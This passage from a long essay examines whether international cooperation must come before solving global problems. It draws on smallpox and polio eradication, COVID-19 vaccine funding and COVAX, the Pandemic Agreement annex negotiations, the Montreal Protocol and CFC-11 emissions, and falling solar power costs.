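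Rivalry helped more than it hurt once both governments were taking part. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* points out that the programme let the two governments keep competing for influence in developing countries while each got rid of imported cases. American officials told audiences at home that disease bred communism, so fighting smallpox was part of the Cold War. CSIS also argues that none of this would have happened without the WHO as a forum. An international organization was needed, then, but it had nothing like the powers Einstein wanted, and Venediktov could promise vaccine only one year at a time.

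The eradication of smallpox refutes the priority claim, that no global problem can be solved before states reach a political settlement. Smallpox was one of the worst diseases in history, and people eradicated it while the great powers were arming against each other and backing opposite sides in wars. The only agreement they needed was on a health budget, which passed by a two-vote margin and settled none of their larger disputes.

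Cooperation on smallpox did not produce trust about weapons either. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Sandakhchiev, who directed a Soviet virus institute in Siberia, recalls that each side strongly suspected the other might turn smallpox research into weapons. The suspicion of his own country was justified. The Soviet government had supplied most of the vaccine, but it also ran a secret programme that produced smallpox virus by the ton, according to Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who moved to the United States in 1992. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and later generations grew up without immunity.

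### Polio, where the teams have to keep coming back

In 1988, when polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, the WHO's members decided to eradicate it by 2000. In 2025 there were 52 cases of wild polio, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan (Herriman, 2026, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*). The campaign has prevented almost all the paralysis it set out to prevent, but after 38 years and more than $20 billion it hasn't eradicated the disease.

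Polio cases have risen in Afghanistan this year and fallen in Pakistan. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by late October, already twice the country's total for 2025. Afghan officials blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026) reports six cases in Pakistan by early October, five of them in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. About one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so these 48 cases probably represent nearly 10,000 infections, most of them in children who never looked ill.

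Conflict keeps vaccinators away from some of these children. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan in its search for Osama bin Laden, which made rumours that vaccinators were spies more credible. In 2012 militant commanders in Pakistan's tribal areas banned polio vaccination in protest at American drone strikes. Attackers in Pakistan have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guarding them. In Afghanistan the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in areas they controlled in 2018. They allowed it again after taking power in 2021 but stopped it in 2024, so teams had to work from mosques and other fixed sites, where they miss more children.

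Smallpox vaccinators also worked through civil wars, including those in Nigeria and Ethiopia, so conflict alone can't explain the difference. Polio is harder to eradicate. Henderson noted that one dose of smallpox vaccine gave long protection and left a mark that proved it had worked, while polio vaccine needs refrigeration and several doses. Smallpox teams could find cases by their rashes, but polio can circulate unseen for years. The oral vaccine contains a live virus that occasionally regains the ability to paralyse and spread, and one such strain caused 278 confirmed cases in Nigeria between 2005 and 2009. The injected vaccine avoids this risk, but it is harder to give, and Henderson said it cost at least 20 times as much per dose.

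These technical differences change how much political cooperation a campaign needs. Smallpox teams could often end an outbreak if local commanders let them in for a few weeks. Polio teams need access to nearly every small child, repeatedly, for years. That requires the cooperation of armed groups and frightened parents, who are not bound by a treaty between governments. A better vaccine, such as one that gave lifelong protection after a single dose and could not spread, would reduce how much peace a campaign needs.

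### Who paid for the COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its experimental vaccine on 16 March. On 2 December Britain authorized a vaccine from the American company Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, and six days later a nurse gave the first dose outside a trial. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

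Decades of earlier research, much of it publicly funded, made this possible. Public money also allowed companies to run trials and build factories at the same time. A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds a factory, because most experimental vaccines fail. In 2020 governments took on that risk by paying for trials and factories and by ordering doses that might prove useless. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, started with about $10 billion. Moderna received roughly $2.5 billion from it for development and a first order. Pfizer took no American development money but had an American order worth $1.95 billion, and BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government.

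*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani et al., 2023) reports that the US government spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer made. Only $337 million was spent before the pandemic, and $29.2 billion went to buying doses. No international agreement preceded this spending. Inventing the vaccines came close to requiring only a single best effort, which a few capable countries had ample reason to pay for.

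### What the vaccines achieved, and for whom

The best-known estimate of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented is *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), by Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London. They modelled how the virus spread and how vaccines protected people, and fitted the model to recorded deaths in each of 185 countries and territories. They then ran it again without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. They left out China because its size and strict lockdowns would have distorted the estimate.

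Researchers estimated from officially reported COVID-19 deaths that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. Many countries recorded only some of their COVID-19 deaths, so the researchers repeated the estimate using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. This raised the estimate to 19.8 million, out of 31.4 million excess deaths that would have occurred without vaccines.

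They also estimated how many more deaths wider access to vaccines would have prevented. COVAX, the scheme for sharing doses between countries, aimed to cover 20 percent of each country's population by the end of 2021, and the WHO aimed for 40 percent. About 156,900 more people would have survived if every country had reached the COVAX target, and 599,300 more if every country had reached the WHO target. The difference would have been greatest in the poorest countries, where reaching 40 percent would have more than doubled the number of deaths prevented.

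These figures are smaller than many accounts of vaccine inequality suggest. Even 599,300 is 3 percent of 19.8 million. Low-income countries have young populations, whom COVID-19 killed less often, and the targets were modest. Moore and colleagues (2022) modelled a more ambitious alternative, in which countries shared doses according to need from the start, and found that it could have prevented up to 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Fairer sharing could therefore have saved many more lives, but the number is fairly small compared with how many the vaccines saved without it.

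All these numbers depend on assumptions. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But governments facing millions more deaths would probably have imposed more restrictions, in which case the vaccines prevented fewer deaths than estimated. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) made more cautious assumptions about how deadly infections were and how well the vaccines worked, and estimated that vaccines prevented only 2.5 million deaths worldwide up to 2024.

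### Why COVAX fell short

The WHO and two vaccine organizations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020. Countries would pool their money, order from many manufacturers so that some orders would succeed, and receive doses in proportion to their populations until each had enough for 20 percent of its people. Donors would pay for the doses for 92 poorer countries. By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered fewer than one billion of the two billion doses it had planned, and fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a first dose.

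Rich countries had ordered first. *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* (So and Woo, 2020) found that by mid-November 2020 buyers had reserved almost 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries with 14 percent of the world's people. Many of these countries had also joined COVAX, but its rules didn't stop them from making separate deals. COVAX had to raise money before it could sign large contracts, and by the end of 2020 it had only about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries.

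Then governments restricted exports. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine cheaply under licence. In March 2021, as a large wave of infections began, India kept the doses for its own people. By the end of May, COVAX expected to be 190 million doses short within a month, and India did not resume supplies to it until November. The European Union required permits for vaccine exports, and Italy used this rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The United States gave its own manufacturers priority for scarce materials that companies elsewhere also needed.

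Donated doses filled part of the gap, but they often arrived late, with little notice and close to expiry. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly because they could not use them in time.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China and Russia sold and donated vaccines to win influence, much as the superpowers had done with smallpox, and many countries got their first doses this way. But this time the United States and China had no joint programme. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had secretly used fake social media accounts to spread distrust of China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines. During the smallpox campaign, by contrast, Henderson had kept quiet about real defects in Soviet vaccine to protect the joint effort.

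### Would a fairer system have been slower?

Defenders of the rich countries argue that the self-interest that left COVAX short of doses also led governments to fund fast vaccine development, because voters would not have accepted billions of dollars in risky spending if their own country had to wait. In their view, a six-month delay would have caused far more deaths than unequal sharing did. The model results support this, since vaccines prevented far more deaths than better sharing could have prevented in addition. India's export halt also had a benefit, because those doses went to people in the middle of a deadly outbreak.

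The argument justifies first access for the countries that paid, but not everything they did with it. In April 2021 the United States promised to give away up to 60 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which it had ordered but never authorized for use at home. Holding those doses had done nothing for American voters. Governments also bought too little manufacturing capacity, even though they were spending freely. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo et al., 2021) estimated that capacity for three billion vaccine courses a year was worth about $17 trillion to the world, or $5,800 per course, when a course sold for $6 to $40. Each government had little reason to count the benefit to other countries when deciding how much capacity to pay for, so a joint plan might have produced more doses for everyone.

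A different objection is that supply wasn't the only limit on vaccination. The Democratic Republic of the Congo received 1.7 million doses in March 2021 and gave up about 1.3 million of them because it could not use them before they expired. In November 2021, South Africa asked manufacturers to delay deliveries because too few people were coming forward to use the vaccine it already had. When doses became plentiful in 2022, uptake in low-income countries rose, but only to about a third of the population by late 2023. Vaccination also depended on clinics, refrigerators, staff and public trust, and no agreement between rich and poor governments would have supplied all of them.

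The delay caused some of the weak demand. Solís Arce and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in ten low- and middle-income countries before most of those countries had any vaccine, and about 80 percent were willing to take one, compared with 65 percent in the United States. By the time large supplies arrived, many people had already had the disease and saw less reason to get vaccinated. Unpredictable deliveries also made campaigns hard to plan. Poor delivery and late supply probably each explain a substantial part of the gap, but nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

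### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Governments tried to fix some of this before the next pandemic. On 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiation, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). The United States did not join. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly in a video that "we're not going to participate in that" (UN Geneva, 2025), and the country left the WHO in January 2026.

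The agreement centres on an exchange in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, tests and drugs as they make them, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. If every COVID-19 vaccine manufacturer had done this in 2021, when the world made about 11 billion doses, the WHO would have had around 2.2 billion to distribute, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year. However, companies can choose whether to join, and a government could still stop doses from leaving the country.

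The bargain addresses an old grievance. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Technology has since weakened that kind of leverage. In 2020 companies designed COVID-19 vaccines from a downloaded genetic sequence, without waiting for a sample. Some negotiators now argue that manufacturers can get the sequences anyway. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as timely and lawful access under agreed rules. In this case, better vaccine technology has also made the agreement harder to reach, because it has left poorer countries with less to trade.

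Governments left the details of the exchange to an annex, which they still haven't agreed on. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to negotiate. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposals. African countries want the countries that provide samples and raw data to keep control of them, and want users to accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several routes to access. It fears that strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow the work and lead companies and scientists to avoid the system.

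Contracts are the main point of dispute. In September, nearly every regional group that spoke when the talks opened wanted standard, binding contracts with manufacturers. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the European Union as opposed to them. Buder's account leaves more room for compromise, because both proposals include binding contracts of some kind and the disagreement is over who must sign, when, and how much the annex fixes in advance.

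The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March and hope to finish before the assembly in May 2027. Countries can't sign the Pandemic Agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect. If a new pandemic began before then, governments would again have to arrange vaccine sharing after it had started.

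## The ozone layer: a substitute chemical and a treaty that held

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Protecting the layer is an aggregate effort, because the harmful gases mix across the atmosphere. In theory, treaties on such problems either attract few members or require little of them, yet this one almost ended the production of a very useful family of chemicals. Some people think it succeeded because industry already had cheap substitutes, while others think industry developed the substitutes because of the treaty. The order of events helps to settle which is right.

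### The prediction and the hole

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Companies introduced them around 1930 as refrigerator coolants to replace poisonous or flammable gases, and later used them in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids for electronics. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to handle but also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down.

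In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out what would happen to CFCs in the atmosphere. The molecules drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). The resulting chlorine monoxide then reacts with a loose oxygen atom, forming another O₂ molecule and freeing the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

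The theory predicted a gradual thinning of the layer worldwide. In May 1985, three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that October ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, and although the 1974 theory suggested a likely cause, it did not include the effect of the cold. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, where clouds form. Particles in these clouds turn harmless chlorine compounds into active ones, which destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

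### Which came first

Before there was a treaty, several countries banned the CFC use that was easiest to replace. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries adopted similar bans. Pump sprays were a cheap replacement, so these governments could act without a treaty or much research. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed freezing the other uses of CFCs, but American industry blocked the proposal.

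Some manufacturers began looking for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) recounts that they stopped around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much and saw no regulation coming that would make anyone buy them. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

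The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987 and required rich countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1998. The outcome was in doubt until late in the talks. President Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents of limits in his own administration. Britain, the main European opponent, had just handed over the presidency of the European Community, leaving Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead for Europe.

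When delegates signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. An American research aircraft was still collecting the most important evidence over Antarctica, and scientists did not formally blame CFCs until March 1988. Early that month DuPont told American senators that the evidence didn't justify a complete phase-out, but before the month ended it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

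Governments then went much further, agreeing in London in 1990 to end production by 2000 and in Copenhagen in 1992 to move the date for rich countries to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Dugoua calculates that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade of the treaty.

Both Cold War blocs took part. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987, the same month it agreed with the United States to scrap their medium-range missiles. Negotiators had added a clause that let the Soviets finish CFC factories already in their five-year plan. Relations between the superpowers were improving by then, so the treaty is a weaker counterexample to the priority claim than smallpox. But the two countries had not settled their wider disputes, and no authority stood above them.

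### How the treaty made staying out expensive

The treaty required its members to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop selling CFCs to those countries. Members also had to stop importing goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries, and they threatened to ban goods made with CFCs, even if the goods contained none.

The earlier example of ten states shows how trade restrictions change a government's choice. Each plant costs its builder 1.1 and gives every state 0.2, so a state saves 0.9 by not building. Six states build by treaty and four stay out. If each member also refuses some trade with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 0.2, then staying out saves 0.9 but loses 1.2 in trade, so a seventh state joins. Each of the remaining three would then lose 1.4 by staying out, so they join too. Once all ten are in, a state that left would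 save 0.9 and lose 1.8. The total gain rises from 5.4 to 9, and no state loses any trade.

The threat to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty was also credible, because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the restrictions, CFC factories could have moved to those countries, and members' companies would have lost business with no benefit to the ozone layer.

Trade penalties alone might not have been enough for poorer countries. China and India used few CFCs in 1987, but they expected to build many refrigerators, and neither joined at first. Suppose one of the ten states would have to pay 2.5 for its plant. Even if the other nine refused to trade with it, staying out would cost it 1.8 but save it 2.3. A grant of 0.6 would make joining worthwhile, and the other nine would gain by paying it, since the plant is worth 1.8 to them. In 1990 the treaty's members set up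 the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Third, members regularly tightened the treaty's limits. Panels of scientists and engineers report to them on the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes. Members can then speed up existing cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires each country to ratify an amendment. In practice, members nearly always decide by consensus, and any of them may withdraw. Even so, the voting rule comes close, on one narrow subject, to the supranational authority Einstein wanted.

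Russia tested these arrangements in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia admitted it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its CFC exports, donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

### The CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, and governments report their own production. By 2010 they were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam still leaked the gas, but there should have been less left to leak each year, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

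Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found instead that emissions had risen, based on measurements from remote sites around the world. The concentration of the gas fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Sunlight destroys a roughly known share of the gas every year, so they could calculate emissions from the change in concentration. They estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year before 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

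Two other observations suggested where the CFC-11 was coming from. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested new emissions in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 had also been rich in other industrial gases since 2012, and wind models traced this air to eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues also considered explanations other than new production. Changes in atmospheric circulation could account for up to half of the apparent increase. For old foam to be responsible, it would have to be leaking twice as fast as 15 years earlier. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

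Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to narrow the search. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined the stations' measurements with wind models and attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern mainland China, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* adds that a campaign group and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. Nobody has located the source of the remaining increase, partly because much of the world is too far from any station.

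China inspected its factories, closed some illegal plants and announced stricter enforcement. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports the result, using data from the same measuring networks. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019. This brought them to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Emissions from eastern China dropped by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014 to 2017 level. The decline began before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the economic slowdown did not cause it.

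Some of the harm is still to come, because foam releases its gas over decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that illegal production left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam and equipment, but they expect it to raise atmospheric chlorine by less than 2.5 percent. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that recovery would come about two years later in a pessimistic scenario where illegal production took another ten years to die out.

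The treaty passed this test without any country imposing sanctions on China. Independent measurements revealed the emissions, as seismographs had revealed nuclear tests, and any government could check them. But the Chinese government had little to gain from a few foam makers' savings, whereas a government that hides a weapon usually wants to keep it. Detection was also slow, since emissions began to rise around 2012 and scientists published the finding in 2018. They could detect the rise only because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for about half a century. Inspections in China found far less illegal production than the atmospheric measurements implied, so most of the offenders remain unknown.

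### Recovery and the warming avoided

The UN's World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 international scientific assessment. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of this year.

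The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reports that about 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in area since satellite monitoring began in 1979, averaging about 25 million square kilometres at its height. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, and NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, still considers the long-term recovery on track.

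However, the treaty's negotiators exempted chemicals that companies use up in making other chemicals, because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that leaks of these chemicals are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

The treaty also did more for the climate than its negotiators had intended, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The 2022 assessment estimated that phasing them out and controlling related chemicals will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with a world where their use kept growing by 3 to 3.5 percent a year. That comparison is extreme, since some countries would surely have restricted these chemicals without a treaty.

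Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but do trap heat. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs too. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The amendment uses the same fund, and its limits on trade with non-members begin in 2033.

Compliance with Kigali has been less convincing so far. HFC-23, a by-product of making another coolant, traps more than 10,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and factories are supposed to destroy it. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* reports that emissions from eastern China fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023. This reduction is much smaller than governments' commitments implied.

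### Did the substitutes make the treaty, or the treaty the substitutes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that American manufacturers were already moving to safe alternatives and that the agreement was largely in their interest. This fits the economic theory that countries sign ambitious treaties only when complying is cheap. Some facts also support his argument. Chemists had known of the most promising substitutes on paper for decades, and one of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. Companies could also make big early cuts by recycling CFCs and wasting less.

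Dugoua tested the argument by counting how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 possible substitutes. She compared them with other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. After 1987, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to the comparison group. A more cautious method gave increases of about 135 and 180 percent. The number of patents climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed. Engineers still had to test the chemicals for toxicity, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them.

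These results rule out the simplest version of the first argument, but they don't completely isolate the treaty's effect. The proof that CFCs caused the hole came six months after the signing and may have influenced DuPont more than the treaty did. Dugoua found that patents rose just as much for substitutes in products that consumers never see, so public pressure was probably not the main cause. But the proof made strict national laws more likely, and companies would have prepared for those with or without a treaty.

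The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had good reason to pass such laws even if substitutes were expensive. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion over the long term. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at roughly $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others acted too.

Technology and cooperation probably both deserve part of the credit. The first cuts were cheap, and industry expected to manage the rest at a tolerable cost, which made a modest treaty possible in 1987. The treaty then gave companies a reason to finish research they had abandoned six years earlier, and their progress let governments agree to a complete ban. Einstein's claim that cooperation must come first doesn't allow for the part that low costs played in securing the treaty, and a purely technical account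 omits the treaty's effect on research.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could identify and bargain with these companies, and the largest producers could expect to sell the substitutes at a higher price. Opposition is much stronger and cheating is harder to trace when thousands of producers would lose their main business, as with fossil fuels.

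Trade penalties would also be harder to use against fossil fuels. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. The treaty's members also threatened to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but they never did so, because in 1993 they decided that enforcement was not feasible. A similar rule for goods made with fossil fuels would cover most of what countries sell to one another. The penalty would have to be large, because giving up fossil fuels costs far more than giving up CFCs. It would also hurt the countries imposing it, which makes the threat less believable.

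## Climate change: cheap solar power and the option of cooling the planet alone

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat and stays in the air for centuries. Limiting the warming is an aggregate effort, like protecting the ozone layer, but much harder. Solar power has become so cheap that many countries build it for their own benefit, without a treaty requiring it. Spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere might let one country cool the whole planet, even if other countries object.

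### How solar panels became cheap

Bell Laboratories in New Jersey built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. For the next two decades engineers used them mainly on satellites, whose builders would pay almost any price. In 1976 a solar module, the sealed panel that holds the cells, cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in today's money. By 2024 the world price was little more than 10 cents per watt.

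After the oil shock of 1973, Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, started a long research effort called the Sunshine Project. Japanese electronics firms put small solar cells in calculators, which gave them a market for the cells long before solar power could compete with power stations. From 1994, the government also subsidized rooftop systems. The United States spent heavily on research in the 1970s and bought batches of solar modules to increasingly strict specifications, but the Reagan administration cut the budget in the 1980s.

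Germany then created a mass market for solar panels. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed anyone who fed solar electricity into the grid about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price, for 20 years. Electricity customers paid for this through their bills. In 2010 Germans installed more than two-fifths of the world's new panels.

Chinese companies supplied many of them. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded Suntech in 2001. Suntech and its Chinese competitors exported nearly everything they made, mostly to Europe. When European demand weakened after the financial crisis, Chinese state banks lent the manufacturers billions of dollars, and in 2011 Beijing introduced its own guaranteed price to create buyers at home. By 2022 China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of manufacturing.

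### The learning curve

Prices have fallen along what economists call a learning curve, in which each doubling of total past production lowers the price by about the same percentage. If *P*₀ is the price when the world has made *Q*₀ watts of panels, the price after it has made *Q* watts is

*P* = *P*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*)

and each doubling lowers the price by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*). For solar modules *b* has been about 0.32 over the long run, so a doubling cuts the price by about 20 percent.

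In 2012, when the world had installed roughly 100 gigawatts of solar panels, a module cost about 80 cents per watt. If the price had fallen 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, it would have reached 30 cents by the end of 2024, when the total was about 22 times the 2012 figure (0.80 × 22^(−0.32) ≈ 0.30). The actual price was about a third of that. Part of the recent fall may not last, because Chinese manufacturers had built far more factories than the market needed and were selling at a loss.

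The curve shows only a correlation between production and price. More production makes panels cheaper, but cheaper panels also sell better, and research can lower the price without any production at all. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) broke module costs down into factors such as the price of silicon, the efficiency of cells and the size of factories. They concluded that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2012, mostly because bigger sales led companies to do more research and build larger plants.

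### Rivalry or treaty?

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required 37 countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The United States stayed out, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave, having missed its target by a wide margin. China and India had no binding limits. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) estimated that the treaty lowered emissions within the countries that had binding limits by about 7 percent, but did not lower the emissions caused by what those countries consumed, because they imported more goods from countries without limits.

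The Kyoto Protocol does not explain cheap solar power well. Germany had a Kyoto target, but in 2000 solar panels were about the most expensive way to meet one. The sponsors of Germany's renewable energy law of that year wanted to build a new industry and replace nuclear power as well as coal. China had no Kyoto target. It wanted exports and less dependence on imported fuel, and its provinces competed to have the biggest factories. Module prices fell by roughly four-fifths between 2008 and 2015, before governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015.

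The case is weaker for the years after Paris. In September 2020 Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly that China would reach carbon neutrality by 2060, and a huge expansion of solar factories followed. Manufacturers may have read the promise as a sign of how much the state would buy. But by then China already dominated the industry, and the United States and India answered with subsidies and tariffs to build up their own manufacturers. Both cited dependence on China more than any obligation under the treaty.

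In terms of the ten-state example, each country that built its own clean plant gained much more than its share of a cooler climate, because it also got jobs, exports, cleaner air and less need to import fuel. Those benefits go to the country that pays, so it has no reason to wait for the others. The German subsidies are harder to explain this way, since much of the manufacturing they paid for ended up in China and they were close to a gift to the rest of the world.

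### Record solar power and record emissions

Solar panels supplied about 1 percent of the world's electricity in 2015, 6.9 percent in 2024 and 8.8 percent in the first half of 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember. Countries installed about 600 gigawatts of panels in 2024, several times the world's total capacity in 2012. Batteries, which store solar power for use at night, have become much cheaper. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average lithium-ion pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $1,000 in 2010, and packs for grid storage at $70. Ember estimated late in 2025 that a complete grid battery cost about $125 per kilowatt-hour in most markets. If such a battery charges and discharges daily for 15 years, storing a kilowatt-hour costs a little over 2 cents, before interest and losses.

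Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) reports that clean electricity met all the growth in global power demand in 2025. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that solar, wind and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in total energy demand in 2026. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewable power and electric vehicles avoid worldwide, and it produces 32 percent of the world's fossil emissions.

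Other sources still have to meet the remaining third of new demand. Fossil fuels will release about 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. The fall is partly due to the war with Iran, which made oil scarce and expensive and cut emissions from oil by 1.9 percent. Emissions from coal rose by 0.6 percent, and India's emissions grew by 4.4 percent. Including deforestation and peat fires, total carbon dioxide emissions will be 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion. This total has grown by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent a year in the decade before.

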